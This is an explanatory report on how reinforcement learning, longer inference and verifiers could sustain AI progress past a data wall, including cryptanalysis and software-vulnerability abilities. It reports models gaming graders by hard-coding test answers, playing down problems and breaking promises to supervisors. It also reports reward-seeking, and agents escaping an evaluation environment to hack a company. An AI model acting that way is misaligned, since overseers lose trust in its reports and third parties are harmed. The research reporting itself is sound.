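R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, and L is the pretraining loss. C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives R at C_ref, which was higher for models with lower pretraining loss. The slope g is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C_RL, and it was larger for models that had seen more pretraining tokens.

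More pretraining text therefore raised models' scores for the same amount of practice and made further practice more productive. At a data wall, a developer would lose most of both benefits. Larger models would still help a little, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would still add a similar gain until the model neared its ceiling. Shen and colleagues could estimate that ceiling only for their 20-million-parameter model, where lower pretraining loss again predicted a higher ceiling.

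For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Starting reinforcement learning too early was not worthwhile, because a weakly pretrained model learned too little from it.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then trained it with reinforcement learning on maths problems. Frontier models are far larger, so the exact numbers won't apply to them, but the results make it unlikely that reinforcement learning can fully replace pretraining.

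### New abilities or hidden ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do. If it only improves reliability, what the base model learned from text limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. If it creates new abilities, compute could replace text for much longer. AlphaZero, an earlier game-playing system, became stronger than its predecessors by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

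A common test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of 400 on average, it will almost always fail that problem under pass@1 but will often solve it under pass@400.

Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. The base model solves each easy problem 40% of the time and each hard one 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easy ones 90% of the time and never solves the hard ones. The trained model looks better with one attempt and worse with many:

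| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 6 | 51% | 50% |
| 400 | 99% | 50% |

A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found crossing curves like these. *Slowdown After 2028* reports that the base models overtook the trained ones after 8 to 400 attempts, depending on the test. The crossing point barely changed between versions of reinforcement learning, and the base model overtook sooner when training was longer. Nesov took this as a sign that the base model's score at the crossing might be the highest a trained model can reach, however much more it is trained. Nesov also cites an experiment in which 1,000 written examples of reasoning improved models about as much as reinforcement learning did, which suggests that the models already had most of the ability.

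But the training runs that Nesov describes lasted only 150 to 450 steps, while Khatri and colleagues' longest run lasted 7,400. According to Cheng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that prolonged training could increase the range of problems a model solves.

Cheng and colleagues found both effects in their own experiments. Most often, especially in maths, pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, Qwen3's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one coding test.

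They also compared the strategies the models used on 240 questions, with 16 answers to each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after reinforcement learning, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one coding problem, every answer from the base model compared all the pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a much faster method.

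This is weaker evidence of new abilities than it seems. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers, and binary search is a standard textbook method. Cheng and colleagues' own theory explains the results without new strategies. In their model, training makes some existing strategies more common and others rarer, which can raise or lower pass@k.

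The chess experiments support the same conclusion. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it often did so for correct moves that the model had previously given a probability below 5%, but it also made wrong moves more likely. The models became better at considering and choosing moves, but they still struggled with sequences of more than five moves.

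The difference between eliciting and creating an ability matters less for long tasks. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 97%, it completes the task 54% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but to its users, the ability to finish the task is new. The model would probably have to practise on shorter tasks first, since 16 attempts at the full task would almost never produce a success.

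AI models also proved major new mathematical results in 2026. These proofs rule out the narrowest version of the elicitation view, that models can only reproduce solutions from their training text. But the newer models also had lower pretraining loss, so the proofs don't show which stage of training the ability came from. A new proof can be an unusual combination of known steps, which a base model might have produced once in a vast number of attempts.

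In subjects with good verifiers, reinforcement learning seems able to keep progress going well past the point where data runs short. Verifiers make even rare successes useful, because a program can pick out the one correct answer from hundreds of attempts. The quality of pretraining still affects how much reinforcement learning can achieve, and in other subjects it is a less reliable substitute for more data.

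### Models that learn to please the grader

If two models have the same abilities, the one that gained more of them through reinforcement learning may be less safe. This training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, including cheating. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely write the expected test answers into their code, train on test data or play down problems in their work.

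Models can also develop a broader tendency called reward-seeking, in which they act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader is any automated process that scores a model's output, such as a verifier. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that tries to do what the developer intended.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They started with versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other implied the reverse.

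In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could not finish its coding task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

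The late version's honesty depended much more on what the grader appeared to favor. It also sided with the grader more on average across 14 coding tests, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. It sided with the grader far more than the original, with a difference of 86 points compared with 33.

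The evidence from o3 comes from a single training run, and the effect varied between tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried and failed to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Reward-seeking might depend on a model's abilities or on how much practice it has had, but two models are too few to tell.

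A simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied. Suppose a developer trains an AI model on a thousand kinds of task. A trick that works on only one of them has few chances to earn a reward, but working out what the grader will reward can help on all of them. Even if the AI model rarely reasons this way at first, enough variety could make this its dominant strategy.

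Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test whether varied training encourages reward-seeking. So far, the debate about how traits spread during training has relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

However, honestly trying to do what the user wants also works across many tasks. If graders were always accurate, honest work would earn about as much reward as reward-seeking, but every flaw in a grader gives reward-seeking an advantage. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that the outcome depends both on how well a way of thinking gets itself reinforced and on how likely the model was to think that way to begin with. Better graders and a well-behaved starting model should therefore reduce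 the danger.

Developers can also reward good behaviour directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built training tasks in health, science and education that reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model might learn only that graders reward honesty in tasks like these. It would pass safety tests but could still behave badly where it predicted no grader, or a different one.

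A data wall could therefore raise the risk at a given level of capability, because developers short of text would rely more on reinforcement learning and want more varied tasks for it. Kaplan has a similar worry about caps on pretraining. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of Højmark and colleagues' study, recommends checking for reward-seeking throughout training, not only after a model's release.

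## Longer thinking at the time of use as a substitute for larger training runs

A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by using more inference compute on each task. Reinforcement learning made this much more effective. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by Ord, compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably built from Sonnet 3.6. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from its ability to use about 30 times as many tokens well.

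### Ways to use more compute on a task

The simplest way to use more compute at the time of use is to let the model reason for longer, which gives it more chances to find a mistake or try another approach before it answers. According to *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides by OpenAI's Noam Brown (2026), o1 worked for seconds and o3 for minutes, while agents in 2026 could work for days or weeks.

Early reasoning models such as o1 probably stopped benefiting from longer reasoning at around the greatest length they had practised in training. If they had never reasoned for more than 100,000 tokens in training, letting them use a million would not help further. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that newer models keep improving well past that point, but that developers began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

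More reasoning can still fail to help or even make results worse. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on large company datasets, GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in reasoning effort, while several other models gained little or nothing beyond the medium setting. One of those, Qwen 3.8 Max, sometimes filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) gave models four attempts at each of 113 programming tasks. At extra-high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 solved seven tasks that it had failed at high effort, but failed twelve that it had solved. Some of those losses may be due to chance, since a model that solves a task half the time will fail all four attempts about 6% of the time.

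A second method is to make many attempts and select the best. As the pass@k tests show, a model that rarely solves a problem will often solve it at least once in hundreds of attempts, but this only helps if something can identify the correct answer. Without a verifier, a program can choose the most common answer. Brown reports that this raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a mathematics test from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains stopped before 100 attempts. The most common answer may also be wrong. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make the program more likely to choose the wrong one.

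To measure how much feedback matters, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. Even the lower figure counts a success if any of the submitted answers was right, so a user who couldn't tell which one to trust would gain less.

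On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Search is more selective than making complete attempts, because a program explores many partial solutions and uses the model to estimate which are worth continuing. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with it. Search works well in Go because the rules define every legal move and who has won. It is less useful when the model can't judge whether a partial solution is going well.

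A single chain of reasoning proceeds one token at a time, so a very long one takes too long. Teams of agents get around this limit by working in parallel, but Brown notes that some parallel methods use compute less efficiently. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget between independent attempts worked best on question-answering tests and worst on tasks where the model had to work step by step on a computer. Agents in a team can share what they learn, which independent attempts can't, but the team still has to decide which agent's work is right.

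Longer thinking produces large gains when agents can check their work. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures the length of the narrow cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to 14.

### Ord's exchange rates

Ord estimated how much reinforcement learning would achieve the same gain as longer thinking. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition. Each chart covers roughly a hundredfold increase in compute, or two tenfold steps. With more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With more reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%. That gives:

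inference: 60 points ÷ 2 steps = 30 points per tenfold increase

reinforcement learning: 33 points ÷ 2 steps = 16.5 points per tenfold increase

Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes 100 times as much inference compute. With reinforcement learning, it takes about 3.6 tenfold increases, which Ord rounds to four, or 10,000 times as much compute. A later chart supports the rounding, showing that OpenAI's models went from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord also found that o3, with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched o1's scores with a third of the tokens. Tenfold more reinforcement learning thus had about the same effect as threefold more inference.

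Ord compares this with pretraining by looking at the jumps from GPT-1 through GPT-4, where each model used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier studies suggest that matching one of these jumps takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does, so matching the jump that way would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

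The million is much less certain than the other figures, because any error in converting training into inference gets squared. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the conversion on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the others reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two token counts differ only 14-fold. The estimates that Ord relied on range from 10-fold to 100-fold:

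| Extra inference that replaces a tenfold increase in training | To match a GPT-sized jump, with inference | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 14 times | 200 times | 40,000 times |
| 32 times (Ord's figure) | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 100 times | 10,000 times | 100,000,000 times |

The evidence on reinforcement learning also comes from a few charts by one company. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that a better training method can change the slope a lot. For example, Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of an older method, though at much smaller scales. If OpenAI has doubled its slope since o3, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold, and reinforcement learning would be as efficient as inference.

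Benchmark scores also follow an S-shaped curve, so the exchange rates apply only to tests that a model already partly solves. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of thinking, which no exchange rate captures.

### Ord's forecast and the results of 2026

Ord estimated that by November 2025 developers had increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

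In February 2026, Ord predicted a slight slowdown that year and an appreciable one from 2027 (Tremlett and Ord, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, 2026). Ord also thought the boost AI progress gets from adding compute would roughly halve.

The predicted slight slowdown didn't happen. By November, METR's time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, faster than at the start of the year. This counts against Ord's view of how soon progress would slow, but it is weaker evidence about how much compute reinforcement learning needs, because OpenAI's pretraining had begun to improve quickly again and AI systems were speeding up research. Ord had also warned that scores on tests that ignore cost could keep rising as companies spent more on inference. Without published figures for reinforcement learning compute, outsiders can't tell whether its gains still require little compute. The main part of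 the forecast concerns 2027 and later.

### A cost paid at every use

A larger training run costs a lot once, and the developer can spread that cost over all its customers, while longer thinking adds to the cost every time someone uses it.

Suppose a task costs 30 cents. That is roughly what an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 needed per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, by the estimate of Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They also find that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If cost rises in proportion to tokens:

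| Tokens per task | One task | A million tasks | One task a year later, for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | $0.30 | $300,000 | $0.02 |
| 30 times | $9 | $9 million | $0.69 |
| 1,000 times | $300 | $300 million | $23 |

A thousand times the tokens is affordable for one important problem but not for a chatbot with a billion users. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord, gives a simple formula for a model's lifetime compute, leaving out constant factors and training after the pretraining stage:

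total compute ≈ N × D + d × N × I

As in the scaling law, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The number of answers the model gives is d, and the number of tokens per answer is I. With 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, running the model uses more compute than pretraining after 10 billion answers. With 30 times as many tokens per answer, that happens after about 330 million answers, and with 1,000 times as many, after 10 million.

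Longer thinking is becoming less expensive. Epoch AI found that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took one model 43 million tokens in April 2025 and a different model 5 million in December, at about a third of the cost. Developers can reduce costs by training small models to imitate large ones and by teaching models to reason more briefly. But Epoch AI thinks the decline in cost may slow, partly because very small models may never become good general agents.

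*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price buyers pay per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. This is compatible with Roodman and Bye's result, because they track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while many buyers move to newer models that think for longer.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why spending on inference may rise. Models may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or the compute for a task may cost more relative to what a person would charge to do it. Only the second makes AI less competitive with human workers.

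### Which stalls longer thinking can get round

Longer thinking needs no new human text, so it helps against a data wall. It also helps when larger training runs bring poor returns, because a developer can pay for longer thinking only on hard problems, whereas a bigger model costs more to run on every request.

Longer thinking could not replace growth in training for long. If training compute, which has been growing 4.2-fold a year, stopped growing, making up for each lost year would take five to nine times as many tokens per task, using the 14-fold and 32-fold conversions. After three years, each task would need roughly 150 to 640 times as many tokens. How much a model can benefit from longer thinking also depends on its training. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off at some number of tokens in every period, though that number has generally grown. On SciCode, a test of scientific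 programming, the larger of two OpenAI models released on the same day gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one.

If a shortage of compute stalls scaling, longer thinking will need the same chips and electricity as training and serving customers. If each task uses 100 times as many tokens, the same data centres can handle only 1% as many tasks. Forethought cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. With 100 times as much thinking per task, those millions would complete only as many tasks as tens of thousands of copies would otherwise. A developer could still use its compute for a few valuable problems. It could also spread this work over many smaller sites more easily than a training run, which would help with a shortage of power in one place but not with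 an overall shortage of chips.

After an investment collapse, customers might refuse to pay for $300 answers, but if chip rents fell by 80%, the same money would buy five times as much thinking. By Ord's conversion, that is roughly equivalent to tripling training compute. Someone who still had money could therefore get noticeably more out of existing models without training anything.

### Training on the results of long reasoning

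Developers can make some of the repeated cost of long reasoning a one-off cost by training the next model on the current model's long-reasoning output. Solving a million problems at $300 each would cost $300 million. If the new model learned to solve similar problems for 30 cents each, later users would not have to pay for the long reasoning.

AlphaGo Zero is the clearest example. Its starting model suggested moves and estimated who would win. Search used both to look many moves ahead, which produced better play but took much more computation. DeepMind had two copies play 25,000 games this way, then trained the model to predict the moves that search selected and who won. The improved model guided a new round of search, and the cycle repeated. Within 72 hours the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games it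 stopped improving, because the model could no longer get better at predicting the results of its own search.

A developer could have a language model generate many proofs or programs, keep the ones that a verifier accepts and add them to the training data. This is a promising response to a shortage of training data, because the reasoning and checking add something that rewriting old text does not. The method is less dependable for essays or business advice. Models could write, revise and grade many drafts, but if the grader has poor judgement, the next model learns the grader's mistakes.

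Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop are in place. Models are getting smaller relative to their training compute, which makes them cheap to run, and the cost of reaching a given score on one set of tests has fallen about 73-fold a year. It isn't possible to tell from public data whether companies are running the full loop. The loop might level off quickly for language models, or need larger models at each round. It also uses a lot of inference compute, which would be scarce at a compute wall.

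### Who gets the strongest abilities first

When an ability depends on very long thinking, governments and large companies can use it before most other people. That delays misuse by individuals and small groups but not by a well-funded state. Brown notes that developers typically test for dangerous abilities with less than $100 of compute per task, while a state could spend $10 million on inference. A model can therefore pass a safety test and still be dangerous to release if the test uses too little compute. The problem is worse if the model keeps improving with more compute than was used in training, because the developer may not know where the gains end.

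Expensive abilities also come with some warning, because a developer or government willing to pay for a large test can see roughly what ordinary users will be able to afford later. Brown suggests that an ability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold fall. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, it would still cost about $77,000 after one year and would take about three and a half years to reach $100. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, which would bring the cost down to about $13,000 in the first year.

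A stall in training could lengthen that warning period, because much of the fall in price comes from newer models that need less thinking. If only chips got cheaper, by a factor of 1.4 a year, the price would take about 27 years to fall from $1 million to $100. Better algorithms and small models trained on the expensive answers would each shorten this considerably. During the stall, access to the strongest abilities would depend less on having a copy of the model and more on having enough chips to run it for a long time. Training compute, the measure that some laws use, would also become a less reliable guide to a model's danger.

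## Dangerous abilities where a computer can check the answer

Reinforcement learning and longer thinking both help most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and some dangerous abilities involve such tasks. For example, a program can quickly confirm that a key decrypts a message or that an input crashes a piece of software. These checks don't need human text, so the abilities they test could keep improving even if a data wall slowed others.

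### How practice replaces examples

With a verifier, developers can train a model on its own successful attempts instead of examples written by people. Some of those attempts may be solutions that no person has found.

In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Karpathy argues that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Software and ciphers (methods of encryption) meet all three requirements. Researchers can also adjust a cipher's difficulty by changing its number of rounds (repeated scrambling steps), so a model can start with a version it can sometimes break and work up to harder ones.

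The price of a success depends heavily on the price of checking:

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt costs $1. If a check costs one cent, each success costs $1,010. If every check is a laboratory experiment costing $1,000, each success costs about $1 million, and each result may take weeks.

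An attacker may need only one success, because a single flaw in widely used software can be valuable on its own. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei makes a similar point about AlphaEvolve, a Google system that solves mathematical and engineering problems by guessing and checking. The answer to one unsolved problem can be valuable even if the system does poorly on others.

Frontier models already know enough about code and mathematics to succeed occasionally, and they would keep that knowledge if they hit a data wall. But the chess models trained on more text gained more from practice, so even these abilities would probably grow more slowly.

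### Rating the hazardous fields

Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The tasks best suited to training have answers that everyone agrees on. Their checks take seconds, can run on many answers at once, track quality closely, and can rank answers rather than only pass or fail them.

For dangerous abilities, these properties come down to whether a verifier is fast, cheap, hard to fool and close to the real goal. A verifier can be hard to fool and still measure the wrong thing. A click on a message is easy to record, for example, but it doesn't mean that the reader has changed their mind. The ratings below are rough judgements:

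| Field | Fast | Cheap | Hard to fool | Close to the real goal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptanalysis (finding weaknesses in ciphers) | Yes, if the attack can run | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| Software vulnerabilities | Minutes to hours | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | High |
| AI research | Hours to months | Only at small scale | Partly | Partly | Medium |
| Persuasion | Minutes to months | Partly | Partly | Partly | Medium to low |
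| Biological design | Weeks to months | No | Simulators are not | Partly | Low |
| Long-term strategy | Years | No | No | Rarely | Low |

Checking a suspected software flaw takes much less effort than a laboratory test, but it is still most of the work of finding flaws. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 300 runs in which an AI agent searched real software for flaws. Checking a suspected flaw took 11.1 times as long as thinking of it, and checks took up 73.8% of the agent's time. In an average run, the agent suspected 32 flaws and started checking 24. It abandoned 63% of the checks it started.

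A computer can check only some parts of AI research. A small training run gives a clear score within hours, but some methods show a benefit only in very large runs. Choosing a worthwhile question is also hard to score, and models in the TasteVal experiments did worse without access to the scoring method.

A company with millions of users can quickly measure whether they keep talking to a chatbot, but lasting changes in their beliefs take longer to measure. A model could instead practice on a second model, but it might then learn only how to persuade that model. Models are already fairly persuasive without such practice. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content.

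In biology, a program can quickly predict some properties of a design, but a model trained against an imperfect simulator will learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Only laboratory tests can confirm whether a design works, and they are slow. Long-term strategy is even harder to check, because nobody can rerun ten years of history to see whether another plan would have worked better. Karpathy lists strategic and creative tasks among those where AI lags.

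### What machine-checked proofs show

Mathematics is not dangerous in itself, but it gives a good idea of how far AI can get with an exact verifier. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) recounts. The problem had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines long, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day.

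Claude had also disproved the Jacobian conjecture by July, with a counterexample that anyone can check by calculation. By October, OpenAI had a list of 376 mathematics papers, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026).

No training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so models can go beyond human examples where answers can be checked. But better pretraining may explain part of the result, and Alpöge guided the work.

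Another limit is that a computer checks only the statement it is given. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) warns that experts often still have to check that a theorem written in Lean matches what its author meant. This is easier for a famous conjecture than for a new claim about a cipher.

### Cryptography in 2026

Birch noted that OpenAI's list contained no cryptography, although the field is a branch of mathematics. That July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove who sent a message) that was a candidate for a US standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model Claude Mythos Preview found the weakness in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the work needed to recover a secret key in HAWK's smallest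 version from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Birch reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

The same model improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but would still take far too long to run, which made it much harder to check than the HAWK attack. Anyone can run that attack on a weakened version of HAWK and see within hours that it works. Claude found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. So even within cryptanalysis, a model can practise much more easily on attacks that can be run.

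Human text can even hold a model back. Claude at first made little effort to attack AES because it believed that nobody could improve on the known attacks, and a researcher had to keep urging it on. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls this "authority hallucination", in which a model gives up on an approach because publications describe it as unworkable. A verifier can show that the publications were too pessimistic.

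Liu and colleagues had AI agents attack reduced versions of AES and of Keccak, the design behind another widely used standard. In November they reported 13 practical results. Using the models cost less than $1,000, not counting the computing power needed to run the attacks. One result solved a public challenge that had been open for 15 years, and a computer can confirm it in milliseconds. They used open-weight models as well as commercial ones, so this kind of work is not limited to the leading companies.

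Google DeepMind's work that month was on RSA, which would fail if an attacker could split a very large number into its two prime factors. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that two AI agents repeated a known attack on old 1024-bit keys. They cut the computing time needed to forge one signature from 1,380 years to 391 years on a single processor core. Most of the reduction came from better code rather than new mathematics. The agents used a simulated signing device, and a real attacker would first need the target to answer about four billion requests.

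A separate DeepMind paper proposed a way to factor many 1024-bit keys together, but nobody had implemented it. In theory, it makes each additional key about 30 times cheaper to factor. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

The most serious news came in December. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate move to newer encryption, warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had independently discovered flaws in encryption methods that internet users rely on (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics, not in the software, but they don't affect the new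 US standards for resisting quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the findings only weaken some mathematical assumptions or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). This makes the announcement poor evidence of how severe the weaknesses are, but it is better evidence that others could find them, since two companies did so separately.

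Cryptography Engineering says the HAWK attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. If much of the progress in cryptanalysis comes this way, running out of new text would not slow it much. But the same post says ciphers like AES will probably resist this approach, because their designers deliberately made them messy. RSA and similar systems depend on a few neatly structured problems, which leave more for AI to discover.

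### Finding flaws in software

AI has advanced at least as far in software security. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers used AI to find more than 500 severe vulnerabilities in open-source software, and a test called CyberGym revealed 34 previously unknown ones. The best models also completed 14-hour cybersecurity tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and at first limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A few days earlier, more than 100 companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). The signatories included security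 suppliers and AI developers with products to sell, but the abilities they described had already appeared outside tests. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The agents were taking part in an internal evaluation when they exploited a previously unknown flaw and escaped from their test environment, according to Zhang and colleagues.

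### Why good verifiers may not be enough

A model can learn to pass the check without learning the skill. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in their tests. For example, a model that is supposed to attack a program might crash the test software instead. This problem is smaller where passing the check is almost the same as reaching the goal. A key that decrypts a secret message, for instance, is useful however the model found it. Developers can also write the final check separately, as Liu and colleagues did, so that an error in the attack does not carry over into the check.

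A more serious difficulty is that real operations include steps no program can score, such as choosing a target, avoiding notice and using whatever the attack gains. Suppose an operation has ten independent steps and a model succeeds at each half the time. It completes the whole operation about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice raises its success rate to 99% on the eight steps a program can check, it completes the operation 23% of the time. That is more than 200 times as often, even though the other two steps limit the rate to 25%. People can also carry out the steps the model does badly.

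Defenders can use the same tools. The security firm zkSecurity used AI to find seven real bugs in an experimental cryptography library from the internet company Cloudflare, and all seven now have fixes. HAWK's weakness was found before anyone relied on the scheme. Cryptography Engineering calls this a good time for AI to improve at cryptanalysis, because RSA and similar systems are already being replaced across the internet.

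Defenders can also make checking harder. Zhang and colleagues modified real programs to include harmless code that looks vulnerable, so that AI agents wasted effort on it. Across five models, the agents found 39–60% fewer real flaws. An agent that knew there might be decoys still found 37% fewer. But all the agents had a fixed budget, and a wealthy attacker could pay for more checks.

The defenders' main problem is time, because an attacker can use a new weakness immediately, while a fix has to reach every hospital and water company that runs the software. Liu and colleagues estimate that designing and standardising a new cipher takes five to ten years. Organisations can switch to an existing standard sooner, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. But new encryption can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied.

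### What a data wall would hold back

Of the possible kinds of stall, a data wall would slow cryptanalysis and the discovery of software flaws the least. Weaker gains from pretraining would slow both, but models could still practise more and think for longer. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to give defenders much extra time.

Models' progress at AI research would probably slow more, though they could still practise on small experiments with clear scores. This ability is also more important than its rating indicates, because it could produce ways to learn more from the same text, which would weaken the data wall.

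A data wall would hold back new biological design more strongly. Models would keep what they have already learned from published science, so the concern that they could help novices make biological weapons would remain. The low rating could change during a stall, because biological measurements come from instruments rather than human writers, and better simulators or faster automated laboratories would give models more to practise on.

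Long-term strategy would be the hardest ability to improve through practice. Improvement in persuasion would depend more on who was training the model, since a company with many users can learn from their reactions and a small group can't.

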